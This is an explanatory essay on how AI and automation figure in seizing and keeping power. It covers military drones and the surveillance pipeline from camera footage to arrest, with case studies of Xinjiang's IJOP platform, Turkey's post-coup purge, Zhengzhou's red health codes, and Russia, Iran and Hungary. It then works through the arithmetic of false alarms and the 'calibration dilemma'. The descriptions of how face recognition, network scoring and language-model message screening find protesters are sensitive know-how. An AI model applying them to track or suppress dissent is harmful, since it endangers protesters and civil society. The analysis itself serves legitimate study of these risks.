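Military automation has advanced furthest with drones. In Ukraine, both sides have used drones with software that can guide them to a target after the pilot loses contact. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade said it had attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi using only ground robots and drones, but people controlled them remotely. Police use drones, face recognition and licence-plate readers to find people, but officers still make the arrests. No army or police force is publicly known to have machines that could enter a crowded building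 and physically remove lawmakers, as Yoon asked his troops to do.

Machines also need people to supply, repair and update them, so a leader who replaced soldiers with AI would depend on technicians, chip makers and software companies. These people and companies could bargain with him as armies have done. They are easier to threaten than soldiers because they are unarmed, but they may be harder to replace. Forethought argues that AI could eventually do much of their work too. The person seizing power might also be the head of an AI company, in which case the company would have no reason to object.

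An AI system might refuse an illegal order, too. Forethought does not expect AI systems to be slavishly loyal by default, because their developers will face pressure to make them follow the law. But a system would have to recognise that an order was illegal, and the people giving the order could lie to it about what was happening. South Korea's constitution allows presidents to declare martial law, and the Constitutional Court took four months to rule on Yoon's declaration. A careful AI system might have accepted the declaration that night and still refused to drag lawmakers out of their chamber.

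Some soldiers may refuse an order that others obey, but thousands of robots running copies of the same AI system would probably all respond in much the same way (see the last row of the table). The whole operation could stop at once if the system refused, but if it obeyed, no robot would hesitate at the doors the way some of Yoon's soldiers seem to have done.

A leader who planned to replace his soldiers would also depend on them for years before he could. Officers would notice robots taking over their units, and those with valuable privileges would have good reason to resist. Gómez lost the Cuban presidency after much milder attempts to limit the army. A leader might avoid such a fight by automating slowly and citing a foreign threat, perhaps sincerely. Forethought expects military competition to push governments towards automation anyway, so a future leader might inherit forces that need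 few soldiers without planning it.

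## How AI surveillance and automated enforcement work in a crackdown

Many governments already use software to find the people they want to arrest, but none is publicly known to have replaced its soldiers with machines. These systems collect data, match it to named people, link those people to others and rate them, prompt somebody to act, and record the result. Machine learning has transformed some of these stages and barely changed others.

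### From a recording to an arrest

Suppose a woman joins a banned march. Cameras film her, her phone connects to nearby masts, and she buys a train ticket home with a bank card. Police have been able to get records like these for years but rarely had time to go through them. Software can now search weeks of video for a red coat or a number plate.

Police can use face recognition software to identify protesters in a video. The software turns each face into a list of numbers, compares it with lists made from identity photographs, and reports a match if two lists are similar enough. The operator chooses how similar they must be, and a looser setting finds more of the marchers but also more people who were never there. According to CIVICUS Lens' *Facial recognition the latest weapon against civil society*, face recognition has existed since at least the early 2000s, but AI has removed the need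 for human analysis and made it possible to identify people in real time.

Protesters who cover their faces might still be identified. After protests against China's COVID-19 policy in November 2022, police in Beijing traced some people through their phones' locations, including at least one man who had worn a balaclava. Biometric Update's *Surveillance states* described the police response as new surveillance combined with traditional menace.

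To find out who organised a march, police can check phone records to see whom a protester calls. Video may also show her arriving with the same people each time. Software can then rate everyone in this network. It might use fixed rules, such as flagging anyone who called three known organisers in a week, or a model trained on past cases to learn which features went with arrest. A trained model can find patterns nobody thought to look for, but it also copies past policing. If police used to arrest mostly students, it will tend to rate students as dangerous.

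When the system flags someone, an officer receives an alert and decides whether to visit her, or a ticket gate refuses to let her through. The outcome goes back into the database. Honest reports from officers can correct the system's mistakes, but an arrest that followed a false alarm may raise her risk rating next time.

### What language models add

The newest systems could make the most difference in reading text. One person reading 250 words a minute would need about 3,300 hours to read a million 50-word messages, or more than a year and a half of full-time work. Many copies of a language model working at the same time can read them within hours.

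A language model can also find messages that a keyword search would miss. In 2007, opponents of a chemical plant in the Chinese city of Xiamen called their protest march a "stroll". A search for "protest" would miss a message about the stroll, but a model that had read the rest of the conversation might work out what it meant. Models can also translate minority languages, condense hundreds of records into a short file on one person, and let an officer with no technical training query a database in ordinary language.

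Much less public evidence exists about how governments use language models than about how they use cameras. In February 2025, OpenAI said it had banned accounts, apparently from China, whose users wanted help with code for a tool to monitor foreign social media for calls to protest. The users claimed that Chinese security services received the results, but OpenAI could not confirm this. The following month, journalists reported that an Israeli intelligence unit had trained a language model on intercepted Palestinian calls and messages, though it was unclear whether the unit had started using the model.

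These models misread jokes and sometimes invent details. An officer who reads only the summary has no easy way to notice.

### Does face recognition reduce unrest?

The most thorough research on this question concerns China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) uses news reports of 9,267 events of unrest between 2014 and 2020, including protests, demands and threats. It combines these with records of 2,997,105 government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and a list of 7,837 Chinese companies that make face recognition. Police and other security bodies signed 28,023 contracts with these companies. In one, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

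They first tested whether unrest leads local governments to buy face recognition. For every 18 extra events of unrest in a prefecture (an area smaller than a province), local governments bought roughly 0.7 extra contracts in the next quarter. In standard deviations, which measure how much something usually varies, a rise of one in unrest was followed by a rise of about 0.2 in purchases. Purchases were only slightly higher just before the unrest, which suggests that officials were mostly reacting to it.

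But something else, such as rapid economic growth, might cause both protests and purchases. The researchers therefore looked for unrest that happened partly because of the weather. On a day when people are protesting elsewhere in China, thunder or poor visibility can change the chance that people in a particular town join in. The town's weather that day is otherwise unlikely to affect whether its police buy face recognition three months later. They used a statistical procedure to pick the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measures and their combinations. Unrest predicted this way increased purchases even more, by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

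Storms can also damage a local economy, but accounting for local income and tax revenue barely changed the result. Weather predicted purchases only when there was unrest elsewhere in China. This is good evidence that unrest caused the purchases.

Police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. A year after buying AI, they hired fewer officers, and a larger share of the recruits worked at desks. This is some of the best evidence that AI reduces the number of people a government needs for surveillance, though it covers only new recruits, not the whole force.

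It is harder to tell whether the technology then prevented unrest. Police buy more face recognition in restless places, so a simple comparison might make it look as though the technology causes protests. Beraja and colleagues instead asked whether weather that usually leads to unrest had less effect where the police already owned more AI. In their basic estimate,

effect of the weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × A,

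where A is how far a prefecture's stock of police AI was above the average, in standard deviations. A prefecture one standard deviation above average therefore saw about a quarter less of the unrest that the weather would normally bring. Where police had bought both AI and cameras, the reduction was at least half. Cameras without AI made no clear difference.

MIT News' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges* quotes Beraja as saying that the technology seems "effective in chilling unrest". The evidence leans that way, but the estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from almost no reduction to about a half. Unlike the weather, the stock of AI was not random, and prefectures that bought a lot of it may also have become better at suppressing protest in other ways. The researchers checked some of these possibilities. AI bought by schools, hospitals and other public bodies outside the security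 services had no clear effect, and neither did past unrest. Accounting for police hiring hardly changed the result.

The study's title refers to a cycle in which repression also improves the technology. Companies that won a first security contract after a period of unrest produced about 49 percent more software over the next two years, including products for ordinary businesses. They also became about three times as likely to start exporting.

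A newer study partly supports the main finding. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, presented at a conference in August 2026, mapped cameras in China from 8.2 million street-view images and compared the map with data on 136,330 protests. Cities with more face recognition had fewer protests, especially if they also had many cameras. Cameras alone seemed to reduce protest only within about 200 metres, and may have moved some of it a street or two away. The researchers think face recognition works by letting the authorities reach organisers before a protest grows. These are associations, and cities that buy face recognition may differ in other ways.

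Both studies concern a government that was already secure, so they are better evidence about keeping power than about seizing it. Beraja and colleagues state that they are not claiming China owes its stability mainly to AI.

### Selling the technology abroad

Other governments can buy these systems without developing them. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) found 1,636 international deals between 2008 and 2021, involving 36 exporting and 136 importing countries. China had 250 export deals and the United States 215. American exports went mainly to mature democracies, while China's were split almost evenly between mature democracies and other countries.

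Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy surveillance AI from China in years when they had more unrest. Their purchases did not rise before the unrest. Mature democracies did not show this pattern. Purchases of American AI and of other advanced Chinese technologies, such as robots, did not show it either. Purchases of Chinese weapons followed a similar pattern, which suggests that these governments were preparing to repress people and wanted AI as one tool among several.

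Election quality declined more in countries that bought more Chinese AI during periods of high unrest. The researchers think the purchases and the decline may both result from a government's decision to tighten control, and they do not claim that the technology caused the decline. Election quality declined similarly in weak democracies and autocracies that bought American AI during unrest, though this evidence is less certain, so the buyer may matter more than the AI's country of origin.

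The study also offers limited evidence on whether such governments last. Of the 21 countries that bought an above-average amount of AI during unrest, one later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 others. If the purchases made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear by chance about 11 percent of the time. A government determined enough to buy surveillance systems in a crisis might also have survived without them.

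### Xinjiang

Xinjiang, in north-west China, is home to about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. Riots in its capital, Urumqi, killed nearly 200 people in July 2009, and attackers killed 39 people at a market there in May 2014. The government blamed some of the violence on foreign groups. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* says that government control of information makes accurate accounts hard to get, and that some incidents may have grown out of local or personal disputes.

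In 2014 the Chinese authorities began a "Strike Hard Campaign against Violent Terrorism" in Xinjiang. It became far harsher after Chen Quanguo arrived from Tibet in August 2016 to lead the region's Communist Party. Credible estimates put the number of people in "political education" camps at up to one million.

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) combined the campaign's data. Human Rights Watch obtained a November 2017 version of the phone app that officials used with the platform and had a security company reverse-engineer it.

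Officials going door to door collected much of the information. From 2014 the authorities sent 200,000 officials to visit and watch residents, and the app prompted officials to enter details such as a person's height, blood type and car colour. Cameras, checkpoints and devices that detect nearby phones supplied more data. The authorities also collected DNA samples, fingerprints and iris scans from residents aged 12 to 65. They linked personal data to each resident's national identity number.

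The platform flagged people for behaviour that was mostly legal. Using too much electricity, avoiding the front door or having a relative with a new phone number could lead to an investigation. The app listed 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp, and singled out 36 types of person for special attention. It sent officers on "investigative missions" and gave them a form for reporting what they found and whether the person still seemed suspicious.

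Most of the rating seems to have involved little AI. Under a typical rule, an officer should investigate if a car's driver was not its registered owner. The state company that built the platform had spoken of predicting terrorism, but Human Rights Watch could not tell how advanced the analysis was because it could examine only the app, not the central system. Sania and colleagues later concluded that simple rules, not machine-learning predictions, determined who was detained. Machine learning was used more at the earlier stages, to recognize faces on camera and in some algorithms designed to identify Uyghurs by appearance.

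According to a leaked government bulletin, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them, or 64 percent, to camps and placed another 706 in criminal detention. People made these decisions, but they can hardly have examined each case carefully at that speed.

The app also monitored the officials, recording their location when they submitted a report and scoring how well they completed their tasks. The campaign detained officials it considered disloyal. An official in Xinjiang who ignored a mission left a record of it, so stalling was harder to hide than it was for a South Korean commander in 2024.

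The work was exhausting, and one official said colleagues' eyes were "so tired and reddened". Like the Stasi, the crackdown in Xinjiang needed enormous numbers of people, although software determined where they went. It is therefore a poor example of a few people using machines to control a population.

China's government says the region has had no terrorist attacks since the end of 2016. Even if that is true, mass detention alone could explain it. Human Rights Watch concluded that countering genuine terrorism was not a central goal of the platform, because most of what it flagged had no clear link to violence. The app did look for some people a real counter-terrorism system might, such as the families of suicide bombers. But the range of people it covered fits an effort to control the population much better than a response to terrorism.

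### Turkey, 2016–2018

Turkey carried out its purge after the coup attempt of July 2016 with much simpler technology. The government blamed followers of Fethullah Gülen, a cleric living in the United States, who denied any part in it. The authorities suspended thousands of judges within a day of the attempt, so officials must already have had lists of people they distrusted. Over the next two years, the government issued more than 30 emergency decrees, some with long lists of names attached, and used them to dismiss about 125,000 public employees without individual hearings.

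The armed forces used a spreadsheet to decide which officers were secret Gülenists. It was known as the "FETÖ-Meter", after the government's name for the movement, and Cihat Yaycı, a rear admiral, had developed it in the navy. It had 97 main criteria and about 290 sub-criteria, and reportedly held data on some 810,000 people, including retired officers and relatives. The criteria included exam results, foreign languages, promotions, the schools an officer's children attended and accounts at Bank Asya, which had links to the movement.

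A score of this kind is a weighted sum,

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where each x records whether a criterion applies and each w is the number of points it carries. One problem is that the criteria overlap. An officer who sent a child to a Gülenist school might have opened an account at Bank Asya to pay the fees, and might have a spouse who did the same. The spreadsheet could then treat one choice of school as three signs of treason. Machine learning might have reduced this double counting, but it would have needed reliable examples of who was a plotter, and the government did not have many.

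The most important evidence in the wider purge was the use of ByLock, an encrypted messaging app once available in ordinary app stores. Turkish intelligence had obtained data from its server in Lithuania before the coup attempt. Investigators then identified around 100,000 users from phone companies' records of which subscribers had connected to the server. In 2017 Turkey's highest criminal court ruled that using ByLock could be enough to prove membership of an armed terrorist organisation.

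Matching internet addresses to people was the weak point. Phone companies often give many customers the same address at once, so an address in the server's records might belong to any of them. Some unrelated apps, including a music player and one that showed the direction of Mecca, also contained code that silently connected phones to ByLock's server. Independent experts and a defence lawyer helped to uncover this. In December 2017 prosecutors in Ankara accepted that 11,480 phone numbers had been linked to ByLock in this way without their owners' knowledge. By then some of the owners had lost their jobs or spent months in jail.

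Later reviews corrected only some of the damage. A commission that the government set up in 2017 accepted about 18,000 of the roughly 127,000 applications it received from people affected by the decrees. In September 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled for Yüksel Yalçınkaya, a teacher sentenced to more than six years in prison, because Turkish courts had treated ByLock use as almost automatic proof of guilt. The European Court had more than 8,500 similar cases pending. A Turkish court convicted Yalçınkaya again in 2024.

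Turkey therefore carried out one of the largest purges of recent decades with a spreadsheet, phone records and obedient courts. Sania and colleagues similarly argue from their six systems that authoritarian uses do not depend on highly capable models. Better AI might have made the purge faster or more accurate, but the Turkish government seems to have moved quickly without it and to have cared little about accuracy.

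### Zhengzhou, 2022

The clearest example of automated enforcement against protesters began with a banking scandal. In April 2022 several small banks in China's Henan province stopped letting hundreds of thousands of depositors withdraw their savings. Some of them travelled to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to protest.

China was then using health codes to control COVID-19. An app gave each person a green, yellow or red code based on test results and travel. People had to scan in at stations, shops and offices. Anyone with a red code could not use public transport and might have to quarantine.

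In June, depositors planning another protest found that their codes had turned red, though some had not been near any outbreak. In at least some cases, relatives who had made the same journey but had no money in the banks kept their green codes. Some depositors who had not left home saw their codes turn red after they scanned a Zhengzhou code that other depositors had shared online.

The outcry was immediate, including from commentators in state media. On 22 June the city's discipline authorities announced that officials had, without authorisation, given red codes to 1,317 depositors, 871 of whom had not been in Zhengzhou. The authorities punished five officials and removed the most senior, Feng Xianbin, from his posts.

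The red codes delayed the protests but did not end them. On 10 July perhaps a thousand depositors gathered outside a branch of China's central bank in Zhengzhou. Men in plain clothes attacked them while uniformed police looked on. The next day the authorities announced that they would begin repaying customers, smallest deposits first.

Officials chose the targets, and the system gave them red codes without needing any machine learning. The case is important because a handful of officials could use thousands of people who did not know they were helping to stop a protest. A guard at a station saw only a red code, which looked exactly like the code of someone who might be infectious, so the guard had no reason to refuse to enforce it. A guard ordered to turn back people who had lost their savings might have hesitated.

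This worked only because the system was built during an earlier emergency, when people got used to obeying it. China dropped most of its health codes after abandoning its zero-COVID policy in December 2022.

### Russia, Iran and Hungary

Moscow's police have used face recognition before protests as well as after them. Sania and colleagues report that many people who had attended earlier demonstrations said police had detained them ahead of major holidays, before any protest had taken place. The technology can also help police bring a lone protester to court. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-sized cardboard figure of a jailed activist. Police found pictures of him online and stopped him in the metro a week later, and a court fined him. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that Russia had violated his rights, and thought it likely that the police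 had used face recognition. Russia's law on biometric data gives little protection in such cases because it exempts security and law enforcement agencies.

In Iran, the evidence about face recognition is weaker. Protests over the cost of living began in Tehran in late December 2025 and spread across the country. The Markaz Review cites early estimates, which are very hard to check, that security forces killed more than 30,000 people in two days in January 2026. The cybersecurity researcher Nima Fatemi believes the authorities used FindFace, a Russian face recognition program, but nobody has been able to verify this on the ground. The government relied on guns to clear the streets, and face recognition would have been more useful afterwards, for finding people who had escaped.

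Iran has gone further in automating enforcement of its dress code. Police and approved members of the public can use an app called Nazer to report a car carrying a woman without a headscarf. The system then texts the owner a warning that the police may impound the car.

People sometimes protest even when a government threatens to identify them. In March 2025 Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary passed a law that effectively banned Pride marches and let police use face recognition to identify and fine those who attended. A record crowd marched through Budapest that June, and the police later said they would not punish the participants. Even if police have the technology to identify 100,000 people, whether to fine them all is still a political decision.

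### Advice and penalties

Some of these systems are advisory. They give an officer a name, and nothing happens to that person unless the officer acts. Others impose a penalty automatically unless somebody steps in. Most of the tools US agencies use on immigrants and protesters are advisory.

| System | What the software did | Who decided on the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Moscow's cameras | Matched faces and alerted police | Police and judges |
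| IJOP in Xinjiang | Flagged people, mostly by fixed rules | Officials under pressure to detain |
| Turkey's spreadsheet | Added up points | Commanders and ministers |
| Zhengzhou's health codes | Blocked travel once a code was red | The officials who changed the codes |
| Iran's Nazer app | Sent warnings automatically | Police, after a person's report |

An advisory system can become nearly automatic if people stop questioning its suggestions. Israel's army said that analysts checked each target its Lavender system suggested in Gaza. But investigative reports cited by Sania and colleagues found that analysts spent about 20 seconds on each one, mainly to confirm that the target was male. An official who must process thousands of names, or who fears punishment for letting a suspect go, may have little influence on the outcome.

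Governments have so far automated mostly small or reversible penalties, such as traffic fines and blocked ticket purchases. China's courts keep a blacklist of people who have not paid their debts, and booking systems have blocked them from buying millions of plane tickets. Canadian banks froze protesters' accounts in 2022, but police supplied many of the names. Imprisoning someone still usually requires a judge, or at least an official willing to sign an order.

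Simple restrictions can still do a lot to weaken an opposition. A government that could stop 500 organisers from travelling, withdrawing cash or using their phones for a weekend might prevent a demonstration without arresting anyone. Blocking them would require only a list of names and systems that already check everyone's identity, not advanced AI. Machine learning would be most useful for drawing up the list.

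## False alarms, missed threats and other limits of AI surveillance

A list of suspects generated by software will include some harmless people and miss some dangerous ones. These errors matter most when the government uses the list to find something rare, such as the few people in a large country who are planning an attack.

### The arithmetic of rare threats

Suppose a country has 50 million people, of whom 5,000 are preparing attacks. A system rates everyone and flags those who score above a threshold. At a loose setting, it catches 90 percent of the attackers and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. At a strict setting, it catches 60 percent and wrongly flags 0.1 percent. (All these numbers are invented.)

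| Setting | Attackers caught | Attackers missed | Harmless people flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 4,500 | 500 | about 500,000 | 0.9 percent |
| Strict | 3,000 | 2,000 | about 50,000 | 5.7 percent |

More than 99 percent of the people flagged at the loose setting are harmless. Harmless people outnumber attackers by about 10,000 to one, so even a small error rate among them produces far more false alarms than correct ones. Overall accuracy makes the setting sound better than it is, since a system that flagged nobody would be right about 99.99 percent of the population.

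In general, if a share b of the population are attackers, and the system catches a share s of them and wrongly flags a share f of everyone else, then

share of flags that are right = sb / [sb + f(1 − b)].

In this country, one person in 10,000 is an attacker. For half the flags to be right while the system still caught 90 percent of attackers, the share of non-attackers it flags would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 11,000.

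A large country could check all these people. If each check took one officer a day, the loose setting would need about 2,300 officers working for a year and the strict setting about 240. But an officer using the loose setting would meet about 111 harmless people for every attacker, and might well stop looking carefully.

A second test of the people flagged can greatly reduce false alarms. If it had the same error rates as the loose setting but made unrelated mistakes, 4,050 attackers and about 5,000 harmless people would remain flagged, so 45 percent of the remaining flags would be right. But two tests that both relied on phone records would tend to make the same mistakes, and a second test cannot catch attackers the first one missed.

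### The calibration dilemma

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that the trade-off between false alarms and missed threats is a political problem for autocrats, which they call the calibration dilemma. A government that flags people too readily punishes many innocent people and causes a backlash, but if it flags too few, real opponents can organise undetected. They expect governments to alternate between these, tightening control at sensitive moments and abruptly loosening it when people object, a pattern they call "threshold whiplash".

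They give three reasons why better technology will not solve the problem. The first is that serious threats are rare. The second is that people adapt once they know what the system flags, by using coded language or leaving their phones at home. Attackers have the most reason to adapt, so adaptation probably lowers the share of attackers caught without doing much to reduce false alarms. The third is that officials distort the data. Local officials may hide incidents from superiors who demand stability and exaggerate threats to superiors who demand vigilance.

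False alarms don't always cause a backlash. If police only watch the people a system flags, most of them may never find out. Even mass detention can be popular. El Salvador has detained more than 1 percent of its people since 2022, a larger share than the loose setting would flag, yet President Bukele has stayed popular because murders have fallen. False alarms are probably more dangerous to a ruler when the public sees no benefit from the policy behind them.

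### The blank-paper protests

Anastasopoulos and Lian's main example is the end of China's zero-COVID policy. On 24 November 2022 a fire in a tower block in Urumqi killed ten people, and many Chinese people believed lockdown measures were partly to blame. Protests broke out in several cities over the following days. Protesters held up blank sheets of paper, which expressed dissent without words the authorities could ban. On 7 December the government announced its most sweeping relaxation of the rules.

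Anastasopoulos and Lian blame the health codes for much of the anger. Some people had to quarantine because of mistaken red codes, without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal, and officials in Zhengzhou had used red codes to stop bank depositors from protesting. The surveillance system, designed to identify individuals, struggled to contain a mass protest. The government then loosened its rules, changed its message and punished some of the protesters. The University of Georgia's *The “Calibration Dilemma”*, a summary of the research, goes further, claiming that AI-enabled monitoring generated widespread unrest by flagging enormous numbers of people.

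A more accurate system would probably not have prevented the protests. The health codes rated people's risk of infection, so a mistaken red code was not a false alarm about a dissident. The red codes in Zhengzhou were deliberate. Lockdowns confined whole neighbourhoods, including people with green codes, so correcting every code would not have let them out.

The policy was also failing for other reasons. *The Sudden End of Zero-Covid* (Pei, 2023) shows that the more infectious Omicron variant was already spreading quickly under the restrictions, and that official figures passed 4,000 new infections a day around the end of November. Local governments were running short of money. In the first eight months of 2022, their spending rose faster than their revenue, and the funds that include their income from land sales shrank by nearly 27 percent. China's leader, Xi Jinping, had begun to relax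 the policy on 10 November, two weeks before the fire.

Pei concludes that the protests were a secondary cause, which turned a gradual exit from zero-COVID into a sudden one. The timing supports him. On 27 November the Communist Party's newspaper, *People's Daily*, printed a front-page commentary that promised to maintain the policy. The next day's commentary, under the same pen name, didn't mention zero-COVID. Pei infers from this and other clues that Xi made the decision at an unannounced meeting on 27 November, the second day of the main protests. He also thinks the government could have crushed the protests quickly if it had wanted to.

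Other accounts weigh the causes differently. In the South China Morning Post's *How political and economic pressure led to Beijing’s abrupt U-turn on zero-Covid*, Deng Yuwen, a former editor at a party newspaper, called the protests a major factor in speeding up the policy change. *The Collapse of Zero-COVID* instead attributes the rush to local governments, which took Beijing's signals as permission to reopen and moved faster than Beijing did. None of these explanations depends on an algorithm having the wrong threshold.

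The episode does show a narrower weakness of surveillance. The authorities failed to stop the crowds from forming, although police in Beijing traced some protesters afterwards. Patricia Thornton, who studies Chinese politics, describes the movement as a mixture of struggling workers, city-dwellers and students tired of lockdowns, and Chinese students abroad. The government searched for "foreign forces" behind the movement, but it may have had no central organiser.

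In 2024, Chinese officials also misjudged a gathering that had no political grievance behind it, even though their cameras were working. Students in Zhengzhou began cycling 65 kilometres through the night to Kaifeng, and eventually tens of thousands of them joined in. *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* (Weber, 2025) reports that the authorities had watched the rides for weeks with drones and cameras, yet the size of the crowds still shocked them.

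### The ruler's information problem

A ruler who punishes dissent also makes it harder to find out what people think, because citizens hide their opinions and public support looks stronger than it is. Information from officials can be unreliable too. *Juking the Stats* explains that central governments often use economic statistics to monitor lower officials cheaply, which gives those officials a reason to manipulate the figures.

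Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argued in *Spirals of Delusion* that AI would more likely worsen this problem than solve it. Some people had expected AI to solve it by collecting so much data that nobody could hide. But a model trained on false reports will repeat them, and it can reinforce its own mistakes when arrests that follow a false alarm go back into its data. Democracies have this problem too, but journalists, courts and opposition parties are more likely to expose it there. In *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, Farrell (2023) described these arguments as "plausibility claims" and pointed to better evidence from the political scientist Eddie Yang.

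Yang collected 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social media site, and obtained a model that a Chinese company used to rate how politically sensitive a post was. He found that self-censorship made such models worse at recognising the most sensitive posts, because people had avoided writing them and the models had few examples to learn from. Adding more Weibo posts barely helped, because they had the same gaps. Adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where people wrote more freely, improved accuracy significantly.

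Yang and Roberts (2023), in *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, conclude that data from democracies can help autocracies build better tools of repression. This data has limits, because people on Weibo use coded phrases that may not appear on foreign sites (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Yang's result may also be weaker outside China. In international surveys, Chinese respondents seem unusually reluctant to answer questions about their government, while people in most other autocracies answer them about as readily as people elsewhere.

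This problem could be especially serious during an emergency seizure of power, because people start saying things they did not say before. A model developed in quieter times would have been trained on few examples of such speech, and the ruler would most need to understand it during the emergency.

Weber makes the best case against this pessimism. Cameras and other sensors can send information straight to national leaders, bypassing officials who might distort it to protect their careers. Beijing already shares such a system with neighbouring Hebei province, though reports from Tibet still pass through layers of officials. Direct data should make it harder for a mayor to hide a riot. It is much less useful for measuring private opinions, and the Kaifeng rides suggest that leaders can still misread a crowd they can see.

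In a model by Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?*, severe repression hides the ruler's true popularity from both him and his opponents. His opponents may then miss a good chance to overthrow him, but he has to decide whether to mobilise his forces without knowing whether he needs them.

### Intimidation without accuracy

All of this assumes that the ruler wants accuracy, but one who wants to frighten people may not care whether everyone on the list is guilty. Turkey's government jailed people after wrongly linking them to the ByLock app, and its purge still removed many of its opponents.

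False alarms weaken deterrence much less than they weaken detection. Suppose the system described earlier looked for people who planned to join a banned protest, and the government punished everyone it flagged. At the loose setting, someone who joined would have a 90 percent chance of punishment, and someone who stayed at home would have a 1 percent chance. That difference of 89 percentage points would give people a strong reason to stay at home. If would-be protesters were as rare as the attackers, more than 99 percent of those punished would be innocent, but the threat would still work. At the strict setting, the difference would be only about 60 points.

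Intimidation does require some accuracy. If the government punished half of the people who stayed at home, obedience would offer much less protection. Intimidation also needs people to carry out the penalties because, as Lian (2026) writes in *Authoritarian AI’s Last-Mile Problem*, "seeing is not enforcing". Half a million penalties would be a lot of work.

The threat of surveillance may deter protesters even if no one is penalized. EA Crux Project's *Political Power Lock-in* quotes Oxford research about a planned demonstration in Argentina. Two days beforehand, the government threatened to identify participants with face recognition and cut their social benefits, and only a few people turned up. The account is second-hand and doesn't show how many people would have come without the threat. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that fear can make people obey even when the state can't watch them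 all. They call this a "panopticon bluff", after a prison design in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching, and argue that it can fail once people see the system make mistakes. Iranian women have continued to go out without headscarves despite the cameras, and Hungary's threat to identify Pride marchers in 2025 didn't keep them away.

A ruler may instead want to remove the leaders of the opposition. If the police already have a list of 2,000 activists, 1,000 of whom are organising protests, the loose setting would correctly flag 900 organisers and wrongly flag ten other activists, so 99 percent of its flags would be right. The system's error rates are the same as before, but half the people on this list are organisers. Often the police only want to know where a particular person is, which requires no prediction. Anastasopoulos and Lian agree that AI works much better for this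 than for finding unknown threats among millions of people.

This is probably the most useful form of AI surveillance for someone trying to seize power, because perhaps only a few hundred people could organise resistance in the first days. It would be less effective against a movement like the blank-paper protests, which had no obvious leaders to arrest.

| Aim | How much accuracy matters |
|---|---|
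| Stop rare attacks | A great deal, because both false alarms and missed attackers are costly |
| Learn what the public thinks | A great deal, and honest data may matter more than a better model |
| Arrest known organisers | Police need the right person and place, but little prediction |
| Purge the state of opponents | Fairly little, if the ruler can replace the people he dismisses |
| Frighten the public | Fairly little, as long as most obedient people escape punishment |

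The evidence from China that face recognition reduced unrest fits the lower half of this table. People may have stayed at home because they expected the police to recognise them, so unrest could have fallen even if the police had not predicted who would protest.

### Whether better models change the arithmetic

Better models could make a larger share of flags correct by lowering error rates. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic of rare events, which is true of the formula but not of the numbers that go into it. If the loose setting's false-alarm rate fell from 1 percent to 0.1 percent and it still caught 90 percent of attackers, about 8 percent of the people it flagged would be attackers. At a rate of 0.01 percent, 47 percent would be, and checking everyone it flagged would be quite practical.

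Newer models also make it much easier to check flagged people a second time. Weber reports that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek can help police search hundreds of thousands of cameras for someone in a green hoodie. A language model could similarly read the records of all 500,000 people the loose setting flagged and clear those with an innocent explanation. This would save police a lot of time, though the model might also invent a suspicious pattern in someone's file.

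Better models cannot easily make up for missing evidence. Most countries have had few attackers for a model to learn from, and the next attacker may behave differently from the last. Some attackers decide to act only shortly beforehand, and others leave almost no trace in the data.

Automating decisions could also make errors more harmful. In March 2025 the technology company Lenovo introduced a city-management system that can carry out decisions as well as suggest them. Its first users were the Chinese cities of Yichang and Wuyishan. People still set the system's goals and approve crucial decisions, according to Weber. If a government stopped requiring that approval for travel bans, a false alarm could get someone banned from travelling before any officer had reviewed it.

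No government seems to have published error rates for a system that uses recent AI models to predict political violence across a whole population. Even a government that wanted to measure them would find it difficult, because police who arrest a harmless person may record that they prevented an attack, and nobody can easily show that the attack would never have happened.

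## Seizures by officers, officials and technical experts

An unelected engineer or official often decides how many false alarms a surveillance system may raise. In a crisis, a small group of such people might claim that they should run the whole country. Military juntas have made this claim most often, usually alongside economists.

### How a group differs from a strongman

A technocratic group depends less on public admiration than a strongman does. It mostly needs people to keep quiet and leave government to the specialists. SSRC's *Industrialization and Authoritarianism in Latin America*, a 1978 essay on South America's military regimes, describes rulers who were content with public apathy and had little interest in winning mass support. A technocratic group therefore has less use for the surge of popularity that may follow an attack, but it also has fewer loyal followers to rely on if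 its policies fail.

Officers command their own troops, but economists and engineers must rely on forces that others command. A group must also agree on who leads it, and its members can turn on one another, as members of the Committee of Public Safety turned on Robespierre. Brazil's army passed the presidency among five generals from 1964 to 1985. Collier (2001), in *Bureaucratic Authoritarianism*, notes that such rotation was common but not universal. In Chile, General Augusto Pinochet kept the top position until 1990, which shows that a junta can turn into a strongman's regime.

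The political scientist Barbara Geddes found that military regimes tend not to last as long as personal dictatorships, partly because many officers would rather give up power than see the army split.

### O'Donnell's theory

In a 1973 book, the Argentine political scientist Guillermo O'Donnell called rule by officers and experts "bureaucratic authoritarianism", basing the idea on the coups in Brazil in 1964 and Argentina in 1966. Both countries had built factories to make consumer goods they used to import. This created a large urban working class, represented by unions and populist politicians.

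Once local factories had replaced most of the imports that were easy to replace, growth slowed, prices rose and foreign currency ran short. Economists recommended cutting wages and attracting foreign investors, but workers were now strong enough to resist. Officers, business leaders and economists blamed the workers' demands for the crisis and formed a coalition to take power. LASA Forum's *Guillermo O'Donnell Prize Lecture* points out that these regimes planned to stay for a long time and remake society, unlike earlier officers, who had intervened only briefly.

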